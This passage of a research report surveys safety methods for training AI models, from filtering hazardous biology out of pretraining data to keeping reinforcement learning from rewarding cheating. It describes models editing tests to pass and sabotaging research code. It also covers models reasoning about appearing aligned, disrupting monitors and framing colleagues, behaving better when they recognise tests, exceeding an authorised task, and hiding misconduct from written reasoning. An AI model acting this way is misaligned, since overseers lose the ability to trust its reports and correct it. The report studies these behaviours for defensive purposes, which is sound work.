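3. A classifier, here a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scores the others in chunks. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the pipeline removes the document.
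4. The developer makes up for the lost text by repeating some of the rest or adding harmless biology, so that the model still trains on the planned number of tokens.

For a stricter filter, the developer can skip the classifier and remove every document that the keyword search flags.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a separate stage with more scientific text. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on dual-use biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, while guessing scores 25%, so they excluded 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also added a version that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model gives each answer.

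| Filter in main stage / final stage | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords / keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords / keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier in both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but stayed roughly ten points above chance when the options were shown, so they had either kept some knowledge or found remaining clues in the wording. Filtering did little harm to general ability. The apparent gains in the last column come mostly from a single reading test, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

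Building and running the full pipeline took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model. The share of hardware time was larger, since filtering used 80 processors for a day and a half. That is 2,880 processor-hours, about 18% of the 15,600 needed for one training run. But a developer can reuse the filtered text for several models, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

Anthropic tried filtering on its own pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without. At what they call a medium model size, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction, because only the part above the 25% that guessing scores counts as knowledge:

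(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The developer found no significant drop on any of its tests of harmless abilities. These figures are self-reported, and the model scored only 33.7% before filtering, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose.

Anthropic's experiment also showed why a filter shouldn't be judged only by its accuracy on test documents. Of the six detection methods, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on a synthetic test set. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second step after a much smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without a filter. They suspect that their synthetic documents did not resemble real training text.

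### How many documents a filter gets wrong

A filter can remove a harmless document (a false positive) or keep a hazardous one (a false negative). The main training set in *Deep Ignorance* had 409,935,485 documents, and the keyword search flagged 8.42% of them. In a labelled test set, the search flagged 98.21% of the hazardous documents.

If 0.5% of the training set, or 2.05 million documents, is hazardous and the search works as well there as in the test, it would catch 2.01 million hazardous documents and miss about 37,000. The search flags 34.5 million documents in all, so 32.5 million of those would be harmless.

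Adding the classifier changes the balance. In one version, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two steps together removed only 0.94% of documents, or 3.9 million. If we assume that the classifier recognises 90% of the hazardous documents that reach it, the two filters compare as follows:

| | Keywords alone | Keywords and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 2.01 million | 1.81 million |
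| Harmless documents removed | 32.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Hazardous documents left in | 37,000 | 238,000 |

The classifier keeps 30 million harmless documents that would otherwise be removed, but it also lets through 200,000 more hazardous ones. In total, 238,000 hazardous documents remain, which is about 290 million tokens at the average length of 1,220 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues later used only slightly more text than that when they tried to retrain their filtered models on hazardous biology, although here the text is spread across 500 billion tokens. They preferred to remove too much, and set the threshold at 0.0105 for their main experiments.

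The example also shows how a published precision figure can mislead. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. The keyword search reached 44% precision on a labelled test set in which more than a third of the documents were hazardous. In the example it reaches 6%, because hazardous documents are rare in ordinary text.

A developer can keep more of the harmless text by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their most effective method replaced each medical token with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, models lost less knowledge of biology with token filtering than with document filtering.

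The effect of filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The models' training computation varied by only about a factor of 100, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending a trend line below the smallest model.

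### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parameters

A labelling mistake does less damage if the developer controls where in the model hazardous knowledge ends up. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a training method that decides which parameters each piece of text may change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small set of parameters for hazardous knowledge and treats text in three ways:

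| Text | Training step |
|---|---|
| Clearly hazardous | Changes only the reserved parameters |
| Clearly harmless | Sets the reserved parameters to zero and changes only the others |
| Uncertain | Changes any parameter, as in ordinary training |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rest of the model still works because it was trained without them on harmless text. This method has an advantage over filtering when the classifier misses hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues found that training on the missed text still mainly changed the reserved parameters, so setting them to zero also removed much of what the model had learned from it.

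The method was tested on a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. At the same level of forgetting, it preserved more knowledge of other subjects than a filter that removed only biology articles or one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. In a separate test on models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the mislabelled knowledge leaked into the general parameters as the models grew, but all of these models are tiny.

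From a single training run, a developer could give vetted specialists the complete model and everyone else the reduced one. It would then have to protect the complete model from theft, which would not be necessary if it had filtered the training data instead.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. The method trains an existing model further to move its hazardous knowledge into a designated set of experts. Hazardous text updates only those experts and the router. On general text, the method sets the designated experts' scores to minus infinity before the selection, so the router cannot choose them. The other experts train only on general text, so the hazardous knowledge they held should decay. The developer can then remove the designated experts.

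Relocating knowledge in a finished model requires more evidence than training a new one from scratch. The method freezes the parameters that all tokens share, including the attention parameters, and these may hold traces of the original knowledge. A little fine-tuning might also restore knowledge that has faded from the remaining experts, as it often does after other attempts to erase knowledge from a finished model.

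### What a filter leaves open

O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers to test how well filtered models use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, which a search tool could supply automatically. The researchers note that someone with such a tool could find the information without the model, so the model would add little. This is less reassuring for a highly capable model, which might combine findings from dozens of papers that the user could not have connected.

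Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely stopped the model from giving answers based on abstracts an attacker supplied. It failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model on hazardous biology, as did every other defence in the study.

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people who work on defence. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering did most of its damage in ordinary chemistry and biology. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model read from a restricted database when trusted users ask. This works because filtering does not stop a model from using text it is given, but it offers no control over a model whose weights anyone can download.

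A model may also work out a harmful answer from harmless facts. To study this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and outcomes. In this world, "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as legitimate safety information, but the reverse, telling someone which drug causes heart failure, is harmful. The researchers removed every harmful statement from the training text of a model with 135 million parameters and then taught it to refuse harmful requests.

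The model had learned the harmful direction anyway. An attack that wrote the first words of the model's reply succeeded 30.6% of the time, and after fine-tuning on harmless data the success rate was 43.2%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Real medicine is far messier than this world, but it involves the same conflict, since doctors have to know a drug's side effects and a poisoner can use the same information.

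Filtering also works poorly against harmful dispositions, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. They suggest that hazardous knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so a developer can remove its source. A disposition doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model may need examples of harm to learn to avoid it.

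Models seem to learn more easily to refuse questions about a subject that was removed from their pretraining data. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's model with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They explain that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Filtering whole documents did not have this benefit, and the resulting model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse questions on infectious disease but answer those on neurology.

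### Teaching safe behaviour

Maini and colleagues developed Safety Pretraining in 2025 to keep the useful information in harmful documents while changing what the model learns to do with it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a team that includes Maini, describe three techniques:

- **Rephrasing.** A language model rewrites a harmful passage so that it keeps the facts, explains why acting on them would be dangerous and points to a safer course.
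- **Refusal examples.** The most harmful passages become dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the reply declines, briefly gives a reason and, where appropriate, offers a safe alternative.
- **Annotation.** A special marker appears at random positions in harmful text, with a 5% chance at each token, and the model learns to predict it. When the model is in use, a search procedure called SafeBeam follows several possible replies at once and drops those in which the marker becomes likely.

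The techniques change the training text but keep the objective of predicting the next token. A story that might have ended in instructions for a crime now ends in a warning. The quality of the result depends on the model that rewrites the text, which in this work was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) also uses the stronger model as a judge. The method cuts training documents into 128-token chunks. The stronger model leaves the unsafe beginning of a passage unchanged and rewrites only the next chunk, so the smaller model is trained to continue harmful text safely. The stronger model then compares the original chunk, the rewrite and the smaller model's own attempts, and rewards the best. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Meta claims a relative safety improvement over standard pretraining of 18.5% when training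 continued from an existing model and 14.4% when it started from scratch. A frontier company would have to use its current model to train a more capable successor, which this experiment did not test.

Tice and colleagues took a different approach, alignment pretraining, which changes what a model reads about AI. Ordinary web text contains many stories and arguments in which AI systems deceive or attack people. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest on the forum LessWrong, discussion of AI in the pretraining data increased misaligned behaviour, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI late in pretraining reduced it from 45% to 9%. The drop is large and the intervention is inexpensive, but the test measured how a model says it would act in a described situation, which may not predict how it acts with real tools.

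### When to introduce the lessons

Sam and colleagues tested whether to include this material from the start of pretraining. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and started the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, each model trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. A fourth model trained only on such text throughout, which corresponds to filtering alone.

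With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. They also best resisted attacks that search for strings of characters to break a model's refusals. Straight after pretraining, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe of the four, which fits the view that a model needs some knowledge of harm to avoid it. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% worked best, probably because that model had more practice predicting the marker.

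The results after later fine-tuning are less clear. A start at 20% to 60% is again best according to the paper's summary, but 0% or 20% is best according to the caption of the corresponding figure, so only 20% fits both. The reported error ranges cover repeated sampling of replies, so they do not show how much the order of the models would change if someone repeated the training. SafeBeam has no error ranges because it involves no sampling.

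Starting early did not reduce ability. Average scores on seven standard tests were 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for safe text alone. The models that started earlier also refused fewer harmless requests. But all four models trained on text made safe in some way, so we can't tell from this comparison how safety pretraining affects ability or refusals relative to ordinary pretraining.

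### Training a model to check its own text

Li and colleagues concluded from their artificial world that if a model can infer harmful answers from safe text, making the text safer will never be enough, so the model should also learn to detect when its own output becomes harmful. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier judges each segment, and the pipeline inserts a verdict after it, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict, the pipeline adds an end-of-text token so the model learns to stop there. Instruction tuning then uses replies in the same format.

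In the artificial world, the attacks had these success rates:

| Method | Attacker writes the start of the reply | After fine-tuning on harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting them as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removing them and adding verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The model with verdicts answered 75.0% of harmless questions correctly, so it had not become safe by becoming ignorant.

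Li and colleagues then pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real educational web text. They compared their method with standard pretraining followed by safety training, and with Maini and colleagues' SafeLM, which is the same size. All three models refused almost every direct harmful request. The model with verdicts complied least often under attacks that manipulated the prompt or the start of the reply. It also did better than the standard model after fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data. The comparison with SafeLM is less controlled, because SafeLM also differs in its pretraining text and post-training.

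The researchers assumed an attacker who can reach the model only through the developer's service. Someone with the weights controls how the program generates text, so they could block the "unsafe" verdict or make the program continue past the stopping point. The method is therefore better suited to a hosted model than to one with published weights. It also lengthens every reply, because the model has to write the verdicts.

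### What lasts through later fine-tuning

The main argument for building safety into pretraining is that safety added afterwards is easy to remove. Developers and their customers routinely fine-tune models for legitimate purposes, which can weaken safeguards by accident, and attackers can fine-tune models to remove safeguards deliberately. Three groups compared filtering pretraining data with methods that try to suppress knowledge in a finished model. One such method, representation misdirection (RMU), trains the model to turn its internal representation of hazardous text into noise.

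| Study | Later training | Suppression in the finished model | Measures in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Biology text until the knowledge returns | RMU: 13 million tokens | Filtering: 85 to 92 million; removable parameters: 92 million |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Medical text until the knowledge returns | RMU: the least text | Document filtering: 1.5 times as much; token replacement: 13 times |
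| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Ordinary Wikipedia text | Circuit breaking soon stops working | Hazardous knowledge does not increase |

The last row matters most to an ordinary business, which may undo a safeguard by accident. Unrelated training brought back the knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden, but the filtered model had hardly any of that knowledge to bring back.

Filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining for longer than earlier studies had tested. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, while earlier protections had typically failed within a few hundred steps. They do not claim that this resistance is enough. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors and used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so a longer attack would still need little computing power. Finding suitable text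 may be harder. The attack dataset, similar datasets and the accompanying tests together cost more than $200,000 to make, and compiling truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

This protection may weaken as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, as a share of their pretraining computation, to recover the missing knowledge. This was true of every method, though RMU deteriorated fastest.

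Safe behaviour is fragile in a different way, because fine-tuning on harmless data can erode it even when no knowledge is missing. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave identical safety training to two pretrained models of the same design, SafeLM and the ordinary SmolLM2. Both then resisted attacks well. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, SmolLM2 complied with harmful requests much more often, while SafeLM stayed mostly safe. But SafeLM was substantially weaker on general tests, a drawback that the timing study could not have detected.

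Shang and colleagues then tried to get the durability without that cost by distillation, using SafeLM as the teacher and SmolLM2 as the student. The student writes its own reply to a safety prompt. At each position, training compares the student's probability p for each likely next token with the teacher's probability q, and reduces

Σ p × ln(p/q)

Suppose the student assigns a 60% probability to "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request, and the teacher assigns it 1%. That word adds 0.6 × ln(60), or about 2.5, to the sum. If the student assigned it 1% and the teacher 60%, it would contribute only −0.04. Training therefore pushes hardest against words that the student rates as likely and the teacher rates as unlikely, in contexts created by the student's own output.

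After the distilled student was fine-tuned on mathematics, the success rate of attacks on it rose by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for the same model with only ordinary safety training. The student averaged 48.2% on general tests, compared with 27.4% for the teacher. Shang and colleagues also used the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher to improve models from a different family, Llama, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

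This complicates the case for pretraining. The student acquired its more durable safety after its own pretraining, so early timing cannot fully explain the result. The amount and variety of safety text, and practice on the student's own mistakes, may matter as much. The teacher's safety pretraining still mattered, since distillation worked less well from a teacher that learned safety only in post-training. If the result holds for much larger students, a developer could do safety pretraining once, in a small model, before the large run begins.

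### Results from larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of similar size. Their training stopped once the unfiltered version could answer half the WMDP-Bio questions.

JT-Safe-V2 is closer to a commercial product. JIUTIAN Research, part of the telecommunications company China Mobile, released the 35-billion-parameter model and calls it a safety-by-design foundation model. In *JT-Safe-V2*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain that the model's main innovation is annotated training text. Each document comes with a description of its date, source, credibility, subject, reasoning and purpose. The model reads this description before the text, but the training loss covers only the text. The description can link a sentence about "the president" to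 a country and a year, for example, which should make the model less likely to confuse facts.

The developers also changed the training schedule. They keep the learning rate constant, save the model at regular intervals, average the saved versions in several ways, and continue training from the average that does best on validation tests. This makes training more stable, but it reduces a hazard only if the validation tests measure that hazard. The model then goes through safety-focused post-training, and a separate system distributes tasks among several models and agents.

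JIUTIAN puts the saving from its task-distribution system at more than 30% in one place and 42% in another. It also claims state-of-the-art results in both general ability and safety, but the safety claim covers all of its methods together, so a good score alone does not show that the annotated text caused it. The annotations also mainly address false and unreliable answers, so a well-annotated paper on pathogens would still teach the model about pathogens, perhaps more effectively.

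The existing evidence is mixed on how well filtering pretraining data will keep dangerous knowledge out of frontier models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models learn more from each example, so the documents a filter misses could become more dangerous. Both may be right, with the outcome depending on how many documents the filter misses.

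Companies with frontier models could settle much of this from their own records. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several had said they filtered pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Outsiders cannot judge how effective a filter is without the number of documents removed, an estimate of those missed, and the results of a test after fine-tuning.

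## Keeping reinforcement learning from rewarding misconduct

Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens whatever behaviour the grader scores highly, even when the model gets the score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Carefully filtering the pretraining data does not prevent this, so RL needs its own design work.

### How a flawed task teaches cheating

Suppose a program wrongly gives February 2028 28 days, and the project contains a test that expects 29. The model has to make the test pass and can edit every file. The grader runs the test and awards 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model can add the leap-year rule to the program, or it can change 29 to 28 in the test file. Both earn 1 point, so the training algorithm reinforces both.

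A simple model shows what happens over many updates. Altering the test always works, while an honest repair succeeds with probability s. Each update multiplies the odds of altering the test, compared with attempting a repair, by a factor that depends on the difference in average reward, 1 − s, and on the step size η. After n updates:

odds after n updates = starting odds × e^(ηn(1 − s))

If the model starts by altering the test in 1% of attempts and η is 0.5, the share of attempts that cheat grows as follows:

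| Updates | Hard task (honest repairs succeed 20% of the time) | Easy task (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 36% | 2.7% |
| 15 | 80% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 6.9% |

Cheating comes to dominate much faster on the hard task, where honest attempts rarely earn a reward. This is a problem for developers because they need hard tasks to make a model more capable.

Training can reward a cheat only after the model has tried it, but in a large run the model is likely to try one. If it makes 16 attempts at each task and cheats in one attempt out of 10,000, it will cheat on about 0.16% of tasks. In a set of 100,000 exploitable tasks, that is about 160 tasks on which training can begin to reinforce cheating.

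A model may also learn to cheat before RL starts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) describes a task in which a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the code that checks the answer. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the example solutions used for fine-tuning contained cheating. RL then amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task.

### From cheating to other misconduct

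A model that alters tests is a nuisance to programmers, but emergent misalignment is a larger concern. It occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to misbehave in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether reward hacking can cause it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

They began with a pretrained model and taught it about three cheats, either by training it on synthetic documents describing them or by describing them in the prompt. One cheat was to exit the program with a success code before any test could fail. They then ran RL on coding tasks chosen from Anthropic's production training because these cheats worked on them.

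As the model learned to cheat, other misconduct also increased, although the researchers had not trained it to misbehave in these ways. When they asked the model about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they had it work on code from their own research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. It also cooperated with fictional malicious actors.

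Ordinary safety training on chat conversations fixed the model's behaviour in chats but not in tasks where it used tools. Preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied both worked better. So did inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable in this setting. It reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in over 99% of cases. The researchers think that the model learned in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat weakens the association.

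Anthropic supplied the knowledge of the cheats and selected the vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows what can happen in real training tasks, but not how often it happens. Nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment exactly. The closest attempt was *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with public tools and four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family.

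When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. When the knowledge came only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. The misconduct that followed in the Olmo models varied widely, even between two runs of the same model:

| Model and run | Average over all misconduct tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
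|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

A single test, framing a colleague, accounts for most of the increase. As controls, Golechha and colleagues trained models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved significantly worse than its control, but the result for the smaller model was less clear because its control had also become more prone to misconduct. Training on the synthetic documents alone, before any RL, raised misconduct in Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model. Anthropic had not seen this effect in its own model. Some of the harm may therefore come from training on text about cheating rather than from rewarding it.

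The replication supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's main result. Models trained on exploitable tasks learn to cheat fairly reliably, but whether this spreads to other misconduct depends on the model and the details of training. A developer can't tell in advance whether it will spread in its next model, so preventing the cheating is the safer plan.

Permission to cheat is also less dependable than it appears from Anthropic's figures. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested giving permission through documents instead of prompts. Before RL, the researchers trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model from Meta, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent wider misalignment. Permission may have to be in the training prompt to work, and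 even then the model still cheats.

### Reviewing tasks and graders before the run

Reward hacking is easiest to stop before training begins. A reviewer of the February task would notice that the model can edit the test. To fix this, the grader should run its own copy of the test, stored where the model can't write. The model could still cheat by writing a program that returns 29 whenever the year is 2028, so the grader also needs hidden tests with other years, including 1900, which was not a leap year. The reviewer should also look for tests that contradict the task's description, because the model can earn reward on such a task only by cheating.

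OpenAI recommended a review of this kind in its guidelines for RL on frontier models, published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the company wants AI agents to clean up training datasets, alongside manual review and quality checks. The guidelines also cover models that produce training data or grade other models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that if such a model turns out to be misaligned, the developer should be able to trace every time it was used in these ways and remove the effects where necessary. This is a sensible precaution, given how little contaminated data Khalifa and Khan needed.

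Reviewers can work from lists of known flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and one secure grader. The simplest flawed grader rewards any program that contains a particular comment. In a harder case, the grader computes the expected answers from the same inputs it gives the submitted code, so the code can change those answers by altering the inputs. A developer could check each new grader against such a list and then have its strongest existing model try to break it.

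Review will miss cheats that neither the staff nor the current model can think of. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that once models can reason about how they are evaluated, reward hacking becomes more than a collection of local bugs. Fixing bugs one at a time may therefore never be enough.

A second grader can reveal what the review missed. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a leaky grader supplies the training reward and a strict one only audits the results. If 70% of programs pass the leaky grader and 52% pass the strict one, at least 18% passed the leaky grader but failed the strict one. If the gap widens during a run, that is a sign that the model is learning to cheat. The comparison fails if both graders share a flaw, so different people should write them.

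### Penalising the cheating that remains

OpenAI also advises developers to adjust graders so that they penalise attempts to exploit the testing environment. The simple model shows how good the detection has to be. If the grader detects a cheat with probability d and then deducts P points instead of awarding 1, the average reward for cheating is 1 − d(1 + P). Cheating loses out to honest work only if

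d > (1 − s)/(1 + P)

On the hard task, where honest repairs succeed 20% of the time, the detection rate must exceed 80% if the grader only withholds the point. A one-point penalty lowers this threshold to 40%, and a three-point penalty lowers it to 20%. However, large penalties make false alarms more harmful. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions, and each loses its point and three more, their average reward falls by a fifth, and the model may learn to avoid unusual but legitimate solutions.

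The formula treats all cheats alike, but real detectors catch some kinds more reliably than others. If a detector catches every altered test but always misses programs that hard-code the expected answers, training will suppress the first cheat and strengthen the second. The number of flagged cheats then falls, so training appears to have worked even though the model still cheats. The developer can recognise this failure if the gap between the leaky and strict graders' scores remains while the flags disappear.

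Some developers might hope that a model with good values would refuse to exploit a bad grader. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They trained it with synthetic documents, example answers and RL with a grader that checked whether the model followed the constitution. Then they ran RL on exploitable coding tasks.

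Without the constitution training, the model's cheating rate on a set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The models with that training also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. They did, however, cheat less on short written tasks unlike those used in the training. This was a small model, and a larger one might retain its values better, but the experiment does not support leaving a known flaw in a grader just because the model has been taught not to exploit it.

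### Studying earlier runs

A developer can learn which cheats to expect by reading records of smaller or earlier RL runs. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it conducted smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI said it was doing this to assess the models' behaviour, validate safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

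Developers can also turn records of failures into tests. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions, using a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of these actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. Replays are a good way to check whether a developer has fixed a known problem, but the next model may misbehave in new ways.

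It is also unclear how well findings about one model apply to another. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models became better at the new exploits only when told to cheat, whereas GPT-OSS models improved with or without the instruction. A developer that had studied only a Qwen model would have underestimated the problem in GPT-OSS.

A developer can check whether its list of cheats is complete enough by counting the new kinds found in each additional thousand transcripts. If that number does not fall, the developer has more kinds to find before the larger run.

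### Testing alignment at checkpoints

Testing checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during a training run, can show that behaviour is getting worse in time for the developer to return to an earlier one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release.

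These tests need to resemble the training tasks. Anthropic's model misbehaved when it had tools but not in chats, so chat tests alone would have missed the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) claims more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A control run with the cheats disabled is also useful. The smaller Olmo model drifted even in its control run, and without that run the drift would have looked like an effect of cheating.

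A harder problem is that models may recognise the tests. OpenAI found that as RL for capabilities progressed, o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation, including possible tests and oversight. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 20% to 80%, its measured misconduct rate falls from 8.4% to 3.6%, even though its conduct has not improved. In its guidelines, OpenAI therefore calls on developers to track this recognition and set thresholds that block a run.

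Late tests can still prevent a bad release, but more training is lost than if the problem had been found earlier. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about its own actions and more willing to go beyond its authorised task. OpenAI hopes to rerun RL from the same base model, according to reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That would keep the pretraining but discard much of the later training.

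Independent tests after release can reveal misconduct that the developer's own checks missed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the testing start-up Gray Swan measured reward-hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. These scenarios cannot cover every kind of cheating, but a developer whose internal tests had found little cheating in a model near the upper end of that range would have good reason to distrust those tests.

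### Leaving the written reasoning ungraded

Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of misconduct. If a grader also scores this text, the model can earn a higher score by leaving out incriminating thoughts, so training may remove the evidence while the misconduct continues.

A model's reasoning can be strong evidence of misconduct. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, according to Khursheed and colleagues' summary of METR's findings. Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning does not detect misconduct by itself, but it helps preserve this evidence.

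It also restricts how a developer can penalise cheating. A detector that affects the reward should see only the model's code, actions and final answer. A monitor that reads the reasoning can alert staff, who then repair the task. If the developer keeps only training runs where the monitor found nothing, this still puts a little pressure on the reasoning, but much less than scoring every attempt would.

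OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally broken the rule against grading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It was more critical of Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, though it noted that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning for the safety claims in its risk report. OpenAI found its mistakes with an automated system, and developers could run a similar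 check on what each grader receives before a run starts.

A model's reasoning can become misleading even when nobody grades it. Golechha and colleagues found that some models worked on an honest solution in their reasoning and then submitted a cheat. This happened more often with a strong KL penalty, a common training term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Khursheed and colleagues did not grade the reasoning either, yet monitors caught fewer cheats by the constitution-trained models than by the original model.

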